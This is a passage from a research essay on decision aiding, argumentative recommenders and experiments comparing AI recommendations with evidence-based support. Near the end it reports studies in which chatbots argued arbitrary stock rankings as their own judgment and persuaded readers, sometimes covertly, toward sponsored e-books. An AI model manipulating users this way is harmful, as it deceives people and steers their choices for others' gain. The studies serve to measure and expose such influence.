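An analyst would have asked the parent what mattered. In *Argumentation Theory and Decision Aiding*, Ouerdane, Maudet and Tsoukiàs consider what happens when a device such as a recommender takes the analyst's place in that conversation. They want formal rules for the dialogue, so that people can check how the device reached its conclusions about a user.

Labreuche, Maudet and colleagues (2015) wrote a set of such rules in *A Dialogue Game for Recommendation with Adaptive Preference Models*. In their example, a buyer has to rank four bikes, a, b, c and d, for a city's sharing scheme. The system knows how the bikes rank on price, weight, looks, gears and size. It begins with the simplest rule available, counting the criteria on which one bike beats another, and recommends b first.

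The buyer asks why b is ahead of a. The system answers that b is better on a majority of the criteria (looks, gears and size). The buyer still prefers a, because price and weight are very important. A rule that treats all criteria alike can't use that information, so the system switches to another rule.

| What the buyer has said | Rule | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order on each criterion | Count the criteria | b, a, c, d |
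| Price and weight are very important | Count these two criteria double | d, a, b, c |
| Bike d is bad on looks, gears and size | Weighted sum, with extra points for beating a bad score | a, b, c, d |

Doubling two criteria moves d from last place to first. The system asks whether the buyer would prefer d to a, and the buyer says no, because d is bad on the other three criteria. The system then adopts a weighted sum, in which the bikes score 18, 16, 14 and 12, and the buyer accepts the order. At each stage it uses the simplest rule that can account for everything the buyer has told it. Labreuche and colleagues mention that a designer could add vetoes to the possible rules, which would bring in an outranking model like Roy's.

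They prove that the conversation always ends. Their formula gives a limit of 270 moves for the bike example, which takes 17. If the buyer's preferences are consistent and fit one of the system's rules, and the buyer accepts any conclusion that follows from those preferences for the reasons given, the conversation ends with a recommendation the buyer agrees with. If it ends without one, the buyer's preferences don't fit any of the rules, and the system reports that it has found no convincing answer, which a feed never does.

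The proof also assumes that the buyer is sure of their preferences from the start and that the dialogue doesn't change them. Labreuche and colleagues call this the prescriptive approach, in Tsoukiàs's sense of uncovering a model from the client's answers. The assumption fits poorly with their own introduction, where they observe that people's preferences are often incomplete or unsettled at the beginning. The buyer in the example could easily have realised how much looks mattered only when an ugly bike ranked first, but the proof requires them to have known it from the start.

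#### Reasons a person can follow

A system that gives reasons also has to choose which ones to give. Labreuche, Maudet and Ouerdane (2012), in *Justifying Dominating Options when Preferential Information is Incomplete*, study cases where the user has compared the importance of some criteria but has not supplied exact weights. Their main example becomes easier to follow with labels from flat-hunting. Suppose a tenant has made three statements about the weights of price (p), commute (c), quiet (q) and size (s):

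- p + q > c + s
- c + q > p
- s > c + q

The system recommends flat X over flat Y because X is better on commute, quiet and size. It could justify this briefly by saying that quiet and size together outweigh price and commute. That is true, but to check it the tenant would have to double the last two inequalities and add them to the first. A longer justification uses all three of X's advantages. The tenant has already said that commute and quiet outweigh price, and size is a further advantage for X. The method selects the longer justification because each step is easier.

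The system also varies how much detail it gives. If one flat is better on every criterion, it just reports this. If a large majority of the weight favours a flat, it mentions the majority and gives the details only if the tenant asks why. In close cases, it gives a full explanation.

These papers rely on proofs and worked examples, so they can't show how real users would respond. People may not want reasons of this kind. Labreuche and colleagues cite a study of film recommendations in which a very effective explanation was that the system had been right 80% of the time. That explanation gives viewers a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't give them a reason to like the film or anything to dispute.

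### What a person would think after hearing the arguments

A buyer who accepts a ranking after 17 moves in a conversation might have rejected it after one more. Cailloux and Meinard (2019), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, propose using the person's deliberated judgment as the standard, meaning what they would think after considering all the relevant arguments, so the result does not depend on when the conversation stops. The idea draws on the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, and on Roy's view that the person must understand and accept the reasoning behind the advice.

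The formal definition begins with T, the set of claims that person i wants to settle, such as "I should rent flat D", and S*, the set of all arguments that could help to settle them. An argument *supports* a claim if the person sees it as a reason for the claim. It *trumps* another argument if the person thinks it makes the other one ineffective. A person's view of which argument trumps which can change with their mood or with other arguments they have heard, so Cailloux and Meinard relate it to the person's current "perspective". An argument is *decisive* if nothing in S* trumps it from any perspective the person could have. A claim is *justifiable* if at least one decisive argument supports it. The deliberated judgment of person i is then:

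T_i = {t in T : t is justifiable}

Flat D, the one above the nightclub, is the best of the tenant's flats on three of four criteria. The tenant sees this as a reason to rent it, but the noise trumps that reason. Then the tenant learns that the club will close next month, and agrees that this answers the objection. The tenant can now combine these points into one argument, that D is best on three criteria and the noise will soon stop. If no other argument could ever trump this one, renting D belongs to the tenant's deliberated judgment. This would be true even if the tenant had never heard about the closure and had rented flat A instead.

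Cailloux and Meinard call this approach non-paternalistic because the person's own reactions determine which arguments succeed. It also allows for hard choices, in which "rent A" and "rent B" can both be justifiable. They think part of an analyst's job is to reveal such cases.

#### Testing a model of someone's judgment

An analyst cannot observe a deliberated judgment directly, because the person would have to go through every possible perspective. The analyst can only present two arguments and ask whether one trumps the other. Cailloux and Meinard therefore designed a test that uses nothing else. The analyst builds a model containing the claims the person should end up accepting, the arguments for them, and replies to objections. The model passes if it meets three conditions:

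- The person agrees that the arguments in the model support its claims.
- If the person thinks an objection trumps one of those arguments, the model has a reply that the person thinks trumps the objection.
- If an argument supports a claim that the model leaves out, the model has an objection that the person thinks trumps that argument.

In their example, a politician is considering a promise to spend more on biodiversity because a survey suggests that voters want it. The analyst finds two objections in the literature, that the survey measured people's preferences too roughly and that "biodiversity" is too abstract to value. The analyst's model includes the replies that people's preferences about biodiversity probably are rough, so a very precise figure would be misleading, and that abstract ideas influence many people's decisions. If the politician finds both objections serious and both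 replies convincing, the objections do not refute the model.

Cailloux and Meinard prove that a model which passes the full test captures the deliberated judgment exactly, but only under certain conditions. If a person changes their mind about whether one argument trumps another, some further argument must be able to trump the first. It must be possible to restate a successfully defended argument with its defence built in. No argument may face infinitely many counterarguments, and chains of counterarguments may not go on forever or run in circles. Cailloux and Meinard call these conditions "quite heroic", since even a badly worded argument can lead someone in a circle.

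They prove a second version that needs only a limited set of well-behaved arguments. Any argument outside the set must either lose to one inside it or add nothing the set doesn't already provide. An analyst could also treat some conditions as ground rules, for example by asking the client to agree in advance not to switch sides because of a bad mood.

Cailloux (2018), in *Learning argumentative recommenders*, applies this standard to recommendation. An item is among the most appropriate for a user if it would be among the user's preferred items after considering all the arguments for and against every item. Cailloux outlines how to build a system with this goal and how to measure its success. A film recommender could predict every grade a viewer gives and still fail by this standard, if the viewer would have graded the films differently after hearing some good objections. No user will consider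 all the arguments about 976 films, so the idea is better suited to choosing a flat or a pension than a film for the evening.

#### Whoever picks the arguments can steer the judgment

Suppose an estate agent knows that flat D has a leaking roof as well as a noisy nightclub next door. The agent brings up the nightclub, shows that it is about to close, and says nothing about the roof. The tenant agrees with every step, so none of the tenant's answers reveal that the agent's model is wrong. It is wrong by the formal definition because S* includes the leak, which would trump the case for D.

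The order of the arguments can matter too. In lecture slides titled *Falsifiability of theories of deliberated preferences*, Cailloux (2023) imagines a teacher deciding whether to try a flipped classroom, where students learn the material at home and practise it in class. The teacher favours the idea after hearing argument 1 and then argument 2, but opposes it after hearing them in reverse. Nobody can observe both reactions in the same teacher, because people can't unhear an argument. Cailloux's example has fifty arguments, so a teacher could start with any of 2,450 ordered pairs, and an observer will see the result of only one.

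Cailloux responds with a stricter definition, under which a decisive argument must convince the person whenever it is one of the last two they have heard. Neither of the teacher's arguments meets this definition. He also shows that, with two or more arguments, no observations could prove a theory that infers people's deliberated preferences from their reactions, so he asks instead which theories observations could refute.

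He counts the selection of arguments among the normative choices, separate from the factual question of which arguments convince people. This makes the objection easier to deal with, because when an analyst has to publish the list of arguments, others can add to it. A tenants' association could add the roof, for example. The objection still defeats any claim that the procedure reveals what someone truly wants. It is a weaker reason to prefer an ordinary feed, where the platform also chooses what people see but publishes no list.

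### Language models as analysts

Until recently, someone would have had to write those fifty arguments by hand for every decision. A language model can draft them in seconds, and it can question people in ordinary language. Researchers have given such models many parts of an analyst's job. *Who Does What?* (2026), a survey of these roles, includes turning a problem into variables and constraints, applying a set of criteria, and arguing for a minority opinion. *ParetoChat* (2026) adds the tasks of explaining the output of optimisation software and eliciting preferences.

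These systems differ in how much they leave to the person. In *CritLens* (2026), a user enters an aim, such as choosing printers for a remote team. A language model proposes four to six main criteria, divides each into two to four narrower ones, and compares them in pairs to produce initial weights. A person then reviews the result, partly because language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers and can be swayed by the order of the options.

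*Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) applies a method in which a decision-maker compares criteria in pairs. It prompts a language model to choose three to five criteria, weight them, score the options and select the best one. Anyone can read the weights afterwards, so the decision model is explicit in Roy's sense. But the language model makes all the judgments that the decision-maker would normally make, so it's unclear whose priorities the weights represent.

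Language models could also help find better criteria. *From Weights to Words* (2026) turns inferred preferences into sentences that users can edit, which the film recommender's users could not do with their weights. It also includes a prompt, unused in its own studies, that instructs a model to propose criteria involving a real trade-off, where some people actively prefer each end of the scale. "High quality versus low quality" does not qualify, and neither would any of the four criteria on Yahoo! Movies, since hardly anybody prefers bad acting. A criterion such as "slow versus fast" would have revealed more about why viewers disagree.

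#### Preferences about things people have never heard of

A good question doesn't help someone who doesn't know enough to answer it. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of a first-time hiker buying boots, who has no opinion on how deep the treads should be. They distinguish three kinds of feature. People can say what they want from some features, such as price, without help. They need to see examples of others first, and they need an explanation of the rest, such as the difference between viscose and lyocell fabrics.

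The researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI assistant and questioned them about ten features. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after getting an explanation. These figures count any preference a participant wrote down, so they don't measure whether it would have lasted until purchase. *When and How to Ask* (2026) also found, in a preliminary user study, that no single way of asking works at every stage of a conversation.

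Saracay and colleagues then tested five language models on simulated shoppers who could form preferences only with the right kind of help. Each shopper was a program based on a real person's record of buying clothes or rating films or books. The language model had five turns of conversation with the shopper, then recommended five items, and the shopper picked one. The model succeeded if the pick matched the last item the real person had bought or rated highly.

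Claude Sonnet 4.6 included the right item in its recommendations 94.3% of the time when it received a full list of the shopper's preferences, but when it had to learn them through conversation, the shopper picked the right item only 27.6% of the time. No model did better than 56% in conversation in any of the three product areas. The models asked many questions, but a fifth of GPT-5.2's only asked shoppers to confirm what they had already said. None of the models gave technical explanations without being asked.

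This weakness looks fixable. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced its item descriptions with complete ones. Models released since then may also do better.

In one respect, the test measures the discovery of preferences rather than their construction. Each simulated shopper has a target item from the start and "constructs" a preference by discovering one of that item's features. An assistant would fail if it helped a shopper realise that a different sweater would suit them better. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) similarly tests its assistants on simulated decision-makers who each have a hidden utility function. They may not know their preferences at first, but the function that scores the result never changes. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) explicitly assumes that preferences are relatively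 stable and leaves uncertain ones for future work.

Researchers have a practical reason to do this, since they can't score an answer without something to compare it with. But under this scoring, the assistant gets credit for uncovering preferences, as a prescriptive analyst does, and none for asking whether the shopper needs a sweater at all. Cailloux and Meinard's test offers another way to score a conversation, by checking whether the person stands by their choice after hearing objections that the assistant didn't select. A second language model could supply the objections.

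Language models can therefore already do much of an analyst's work, particularly drafting criteria and explaining results. No one has yet shown that they can help someone form a preference without steering it. The risk is greatest with explanations, because people need them most on subjects where they are least able to spot bias. If a shop's AI assistant explains the two fabrics to a customer who has heard of neither, its explanation will largely determine which one the customer prefers, and the shop may earn more on one of them.

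One result from Saracay and colleagues favours leaving the choice to the person. When the simulated shoppers had complete descriptions and fully knew their own preferences, they picked the right item more often than the assistant ranked it first. This is partly due to the test's design, since such a shopper knows every feature of the target. Still, although the assistant had found the right item and put it on the list, a shopper who simply took its top-ranked item would often have got the wrong one.

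## Giving evidence or giving a recommendation: the experiments

If the item an assistant ranks first is often the wrong one, the assistant could stop ranking and show the shopper evidence for and against each item. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Miller proposes this approach for many decision tools. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains the advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, does the same for any alternative you raise, and never gives an answer. Three of the more than 100 people at one of Miller's talks preferred Bluster.

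Most decision tools resemble Bluster, and Miller objects to them for two reasons. First, they take control from the person. A tool that recommends A can usually explain why A beats B, but it can't give the case for B to someone who suspects that B is right. Second, recommendations don't fit how people reason. A doctor who sees an odd symptom thinks of possible causes and looks for evidence for and against each. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. A doctor who is given a recommendation also has to decide whether to trust the machine.

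Miller illustrates the alternative, hypothesis-driven support, with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, it might list the lesion's colour and scarring as evidence in favour, and its itchiness and asymmetric shape as evidence against. Miller intends this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He also asks why people who ignore recommendations and explanations would pay attention to evidence.

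### House prices

In 2024, Le, Miller and colleagues, in *Towards the New XAI*, published what they believed was the first controlled comparison. They asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high sale price, given six features such as age and location. A statistical model calculated how strongly each feature x supported each price band h, a quantity known as the *weight of evidence*:

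woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Suppose 80% of high-priced houses have a fireplace and 40% of other houses do. A fireplace then has a weight of log 2, or about 0.69, in favour of a high price. The lack of a fireplace has a weight of log(0.2/0.6), or about −1.10, so it counts against a high price. If the price bands are equally common, the model predicts the band with the largest total weight.

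One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for all three bands but no prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for all bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
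| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities people state and the truth, so lower is better. Someone who gives 80% to a statement scores 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false. The other two rows measure over-reliance and under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI advice and rejecting correct advice. (Two of the groups never saw the model's prediction, so for them the figures show only how often they agreed with it.)

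Hypothesis-driven support led to better judgments and much less over-reliance. It slightly increased under-reliance and took no extra time. It failed badly when the evidence was misleading. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and weighed strongly against a high one. Everyone in a follow-up group who saw that evidence chose medium, but the price was high. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for building such tools on formal argumentation, so that people can contest the evidence, but they have not yet tested it.

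Le and colleagues also chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which makes following it look especially bad. If the rates in the table stayed the same with a better model, showing the prediction would reduce under-reliance by 6.6 points when the model was right and increase over-reliance by 20.6 points when it was wrong. These effects would balance if the model was right about 76% of the time. With a more accurate model, people who saw the prediction would respond appropriately more often than people who saw only evidence.

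### Incomes

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Kornowicz preregistered the hypotheses before collecting data and recruited 375 participants in Germany. For each of four people, participants read 20 characteristics, such as age and education, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy.

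| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence on display | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

Anyone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The version with buttons, which is the closest to Miller's proposal because users decide what to look at, had the worst average score. But the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the buttons made users less accurate.

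Kornowicz concludes that people engaged only superficially with the evidence. This conclusion calls for some caution, because 57 of the 91 people with buttons opened the evidence on both sides in every round. It is better supported by how people described their decisions. Those with buttons mentioned 1.6 characteristics on average, compared with 3.1 for those without help. Some of those with buttons may have left part of the thinking to the AI, even though it made no recommendation.

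Several differences in design could explain why the two experiments disagree. Kornowicz's model was right in 15 of 20 cases, or 75%. At that accuracy, the rates from the house-price experiment would imply hardly any difference between giving a recommendation and giving evidence. The two results may therefore not conflict, though this is only suggestive because the rates might change with the task.

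The amount of data matters too. Four estimates give a noisier score per person than twelve, and Kornowicz recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, but Le and colleagues found a smaller improvement. Participants also had to consider 20 characteristics instead of six. The buttons are a less convincing explanation, because people who saw the evidence immediately did not do significantly better than people without help either. Le and colleagues had no unaided group, so their experiment can't show whether evidence is better than no help.

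### Word puzzles and the threshold for saying yes

People can be equally accurate and still make different kinds of mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested for this with 290 people in Britain. In each puzzle, participants saw 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and judged whether a given theme was present. They did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. GPT-4 provided the AI help, and the researchers set its accuracy at 70%.

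Participants worked in one of five conditions: no help, a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, a recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations, or evidence and signs of uncertainty without a recommendation.

Benk and Miller analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let H be the hit rate, the share of real themes a person accepts, and F the false alarm rate, the share of absent themes the person accepts by mistake. Then:

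sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1, Z(16%) is about −1 and Z(2.3%) is about −2. Suppose Anna accepts 50% of real themes and 2.3% of absent ones, while Ben accepts 84% and 16%. Both have a sensitivity of 2, so they are equally good at telling real themes from absent ones. But Anna's criterion is 1 and Ben's is 0, because she needs more evidence to say yes.

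Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five conditions, and neither did sensitivity. The criterion did. Without help it was 1.16, and it changed as follows:

| Help | Change in criterion | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | Yes |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 | Yes |
| Recommendation and exploration | −0.21 | Yes |
| Evidence alone | −0.09 | No |

People with a recommendation therefore accepted a theme on less evidence. With evidence alone, the threshold for accepting a theme stayed close to what it was without help, but people took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 with a recommendation alone. Over 20 puzzles, the difference is about six and a half minutes.

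Benk and Miller don't report a direct test of evidence alone against a recommendation. Chance might explain the gap between −0.09 and −0.19, since each figure has a standard error of 0.06. The gap between evidence alone and a recommendation with an explanation is much larger, which is an uncomfortable result for designers who add explanations to make people more careful.

#### Is a lower threshold a bias?

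In signal detection theory, "bias" means a tendency to say yes or no and implies no fault, though "hidden bias" in a title suggests one. A criterion of 0 means no tendency either way, and the unaided participants, at 1.16, were very reluctant to say yes. Whether the change did any harm depends on how serious misses and false alarms are.

For example, a person with a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 1.16 would accept about 25% of real themes and 5% of absent ones. If a recommendation with an explanation lowers the criterion to 0.82, these rates rise to 37% and 9%. In 100 puzzles, half with a real theme, the person would miss six fewer themes and make about two more false alarms. The lower criterion is worse only if a false alarm is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a miss.

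Benk and Miller introduce their experiment with the example of forensic analysts looking for suspects, where a false alarm may mean accusing an innocent person. Many people would accept several misses to avoid one such false alarm. For a doctor screening for melanoma, a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so a tool that lowers an overly strict threshold for ordering biopsies might help.

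The criterion also fell from practice to test for people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, but not for those who saw only evidence or had no help. Benk and Miller compare the recommendation to a moving anchor. But participants got feedback during practice, so some may have learned that they were rejecting too many real themes.

They add that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task improved people's sensitivity without affecting their criterion. The experts were members of the public who were good at word puzzles, so the finding may not apply to forensic analysts.

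A lower threshold for answering does damage when the advice is bad. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about tiny visual details in films, which a language model nearly always got wrong. In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100. Small payments for accuracy made people consult the AI less, but those with access still declined far less often than those without it. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the AI would get wrong; with a reliable AI, answering more often would have been sensible.

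### Reporting illegal posts

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison that best separates good advice from bad. The researchers built an imitation social network and asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts under the right provision of German law. Some had no help, some saw an AI's suggestion of one provision with a reason, and some saw an AI's arguments for and against several provisions. Everyone with AI help reported one post on which the AI was right and one on which it was wrong.

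When the AI was wrong, 74% of people given arguments on both sides chose the right provision, compared with 46% of people given a single suggestion, even though the researchers had given the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments. When the AI was right, the figures were 82.0% and 86.7%, a difference that chance could explain. If that difference is real, a single suggestion would lead more people to the right provision only if the AI was right more than about 86% of the time.

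This is good evidence for Miller's proposal, although the benefit was smallest when the AI's suggestion was irrelevant to the post and people could more easily see the mistake. The median decision took 236 seconds with arguments on both sides, compared with 204 with a single suggestion. People who had read both sides did not write better reasons for their reports, so they may have recognised the right provision without becoming better at defending the choice.

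### Do people look at the evidence?

Miller's worry that people would ignore evidence seems too pessimistic, at least when the evidence is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 208 people check factual claims with an AI that gave a verdict, a level of certainty and two source documents. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not it gave an explanation. In trial sessions, people had become so absorbed in the documents that they neglected the AI, so the researchers added a time limit. They also asked participants whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, instead of whether the claim was true.

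In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about two-thirds of participants opened every document. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people followed links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time, so putting the evidence on the same screen probably helps. People in the 2026 experiment also relied less on the AI's advice when they used the evidence, but they chose when to open it and may have done so mostly when they already had doubts.

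A recommendation with a good explanation can sometimes serve the same purpose as evidence. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its written reasoning got 72.5% right and caught more of its errors. On visual puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. A verbal argument can be checked line by line, which is harder to do with a description of shapes. Each group had only 20 people, so the results need repeating, but they are evidence against the claim that recommendations always make people careless.

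### Delaying the advice

A designer can keep recommendations but delay them. Miller discusses an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that tried three ways of doing this: people had to request the advice, decide for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The delays slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve performance, and people liked these designs least. Miller still counts them as versions of Bluster, his example of an adviser who gives recommendations, because they only change when the recommendation arrives.

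Delaying the AI's advice can also lead people to underuse it. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice used that advice less, even though the AI was more accurate.

The order in which people see information also affects how they shop. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products with customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews. The summary influenced people more when they saw it before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. People said they found the reviews more helpful, and they often underestimated how much the summary had affected them. A shop that wants customers to judge for themselves could put the reviews first, but many people want a summary so that they don't have to read the reviews.

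In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) let software choose the form of help for each decision. It could give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation only, advice on request, or nothing, depending on the AI's certainty and how much the person enjoys thinking hard. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, who prescribed exercise for fictional patients, the version trained for accuracy led to more accurate decisions than the other kinds of support. Versions trained to help people learn the task worked only sometimes. People who don't enjoy effortful thinking rarely asked for advice, so offering it only on request will not suit everyone.

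*AI Recommendations*, a 2026 AlphaGalileo release about this research, quotes Gajos, one of the researchers, as saying that "we can optimize for human happiness". Adaptive help addresses Miller's complaint about poor reasoning better than his complaint about control. The designers choose what to optimise, and the software determines how much the person is told. The person may not know that an answer has been withheld.

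### Choices without a right answer

All the experiments that compare evidence with recommendations use tasks with known correct answers, such as the price of a house, a stranger's income, whether a theme was present, or which law a post broke. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, so measuring it requires knowing which advice is wrong. But choosing a film or a flat often has no right answer. A tenant who rents flat B because a website recommended it may have relied on the website too much, even though B wasn't a wrong answer.

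Researchers can still measure whether advice influences people. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three comparably attractive pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. The researchers assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of what the person thought, and told it to argue for that ranking as its own judgment. For half the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, income or household, without changing the evidence or the recommendation.

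People who received the personalised arguments changed their ranking more often than the others (59.2% compared with 35.0%) and, on average, moved further toward the chatbot's ranking. They noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced, but their ratings of the chatbot's correctness and trustworthiness were not detectably higher. The chatbot had also regularly reminded them that the decision was theirs. Roy wanted both sides to be aware of the decision-maker's freedom, but here people still moved toward an arbitrary ranking despite being reminded of it.

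Even so, the experiment can't show that those who switched chose badly, because every ranking was defensible. Evidence for and against each stock would not have settled how much risk they should accept, either. Miller concedes in his checklist that hypothesis-driven support does not help people determine what they value. None of these experiments compared people's choices with what they judged best after deliberation.

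## When a recommendation amounts to a decision

Any product can remind people that the decision is theirs, as the stock-picking chatbot did, but Roy's idea of a recommendation demands that they actually be free to refuse it. Four conditions help to check whether someone has that freedom:

- The person can see other options.
- Refusing takes little time, money or effort.
- The person can inspect the assumptions behind the recommendation.
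- The system has not yet acted on it.

An observer can count the options on a screen and time how long it takes to reject the first one. The observer can test whether the assumptions are open to inspection by asking the person using the system what would have to change for the second option to rank first. That person can also do nothing and see whether the system acts by itself.

| | Other options | Cost of refusing | Assumptions | If the person does nothing |
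|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | On the same screen | A scroll | Usually secret | Nothing happens |
| Autoplaying video | Often off the screen | A tap within a few seconds | Usually secret | The video plays |
| Single chatbot answer | None, unless the person asks | Another question, or a search elsewhere | The chatbot will give reasons, which may be incomplete | Nothing happens |
| Agent that buys | Perhaps in a log | A cancellation or a return | Perhaps in a log | The person owns the product |

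These conditions hold to varying degrees, and they matter more when more is at stake. If a program plays an unwanted song without asking, the listener can stop it after ten seconds and has lost little. It matters more if the program books a non-refundable hotel room without asking. A recommendation can also amount to a decision when no software acts on it. The tired board could still have rejected Lyon, since it had signed no lease, but the slide showed no other city and refusing would have prolonged the meeting.

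### What people look at and what they buy

The ranked list does best in the table, but the item at the top has an advantage. Researchers can't measure this advantage from ordinary sales records, because the top result is usually also the best match. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) uses an experiment that avoids this problem. Over eight months in 2012 and 2013, the travel-booking company Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches, about a third of them with randomly ordered lists.

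Hotels near the top of the random lists still got far more clicks. A hotel in the first five places was about 6 percentage points more likely to be clicked than one below twentieth place with the same price, stars and other features. But once people had opened a hotel's page, its position had no detectable effect on whether they booked. About 6.7% of clicks in the random lists ended in a booking, and the estimate is consistent with a difference of at most about 0.4 points over twenty places. In Expedia's own order, top hotels got both more clicks and more bookings per click, so anyone using only that data would have overestimated the effect of position.

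Suppose 12% of customers open a hotel's page when the hotel is at the top of the list and 3% when it is at the bottom, and 7% of those who open the page book in either case. Out of 10,000 customers, the hotel gets 84 bookings from the top position and 21 from the bottom. The top position brings four times as many bookings, even though it doesn't make customers who open the page any more likely to book.

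Ursu also tested why people click near the top. Expedia reserved certain places in most lists for advertisements offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. Each advertisement pushed the next hotel down one place without changing its rank among the hotels, and that hotel got fewer clicks. Ursu concludes that people click near the top because looking further down takes effort, not because they see a high position as a sign of quality.

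So people remain free to reject the options they examine, but the ranking strongly influences which ones those are. Customers opened two or more hotels in only 7% of the searches, so most saw the other options only as a line each on the screen. The data leave out people who clicked on nothing and overrepresent searches that ended in a booking, so the figures don't describe all of Expedia's customers.

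A good ranking also saves people work. Ursu estimates that ranking hotels by how well they suit customers would be worth about $29 per customer on average, and that at least 40% of this gain would come from easier searching.

### When a chatbot gives the answer

A chatbot can hide the alternatives even when it suggests several options, because people don't know what else they could have asked for. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had people in New York and New Jersey look for an event among several thousand in New York City. Some had ordinary filters, some had a chat, and some had both. Participants had a chance of winning tickets to the event they chose, and the researchers measured how much money the tickets were worth to each participant.

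People who had both the filters and the chat valued their choice about 22% more than people who had only the chat. The chat-only group also spent 26% longer on the task. Having both tools was no better than having the filters alone. People who used only the chat often asked for kinds of event that the catalogue didn't contain, or searched too narrowly. Writing requests also took effort, and they tended to pick something near the top of the results. Those looking for a particular artist, venue or team did just as well with only the chat, so visible filters seem to help most when people don't yet know what they want.

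Outside an experiment, people can leave the chat and look elsewhere. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), a study by two employees of Scrunch AI, linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later visits to twenty large online retailers. After an answer named a specific product, people visited that product's page within a day 2.07% of the time, compared with 0.02% in the same people's earlier weeks. When shoppers looked at any product page in the store that day, they saw a product from their own answer 44% of the time, and one from a similar answer given to somebody else 1.5% of the time.

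These shoppers then looked at two or more products in 31.4% of visits, compared with 26.2% of their other visits. The chatbot's answer therefore seems to work much like a place at the top of a list, directing shoppers' attention while leaving them room to compare. But the study recorded visits, not purchases, and some shoppers may have had the product in mind before they asked.

A chatbot used to sell things has a much stronger effect. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book to receive. The researchers secretly selected a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so people choosing blindly would have picked one about 20% of the time.

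| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First among a chatbot's suggestions | 26.8% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| By a persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

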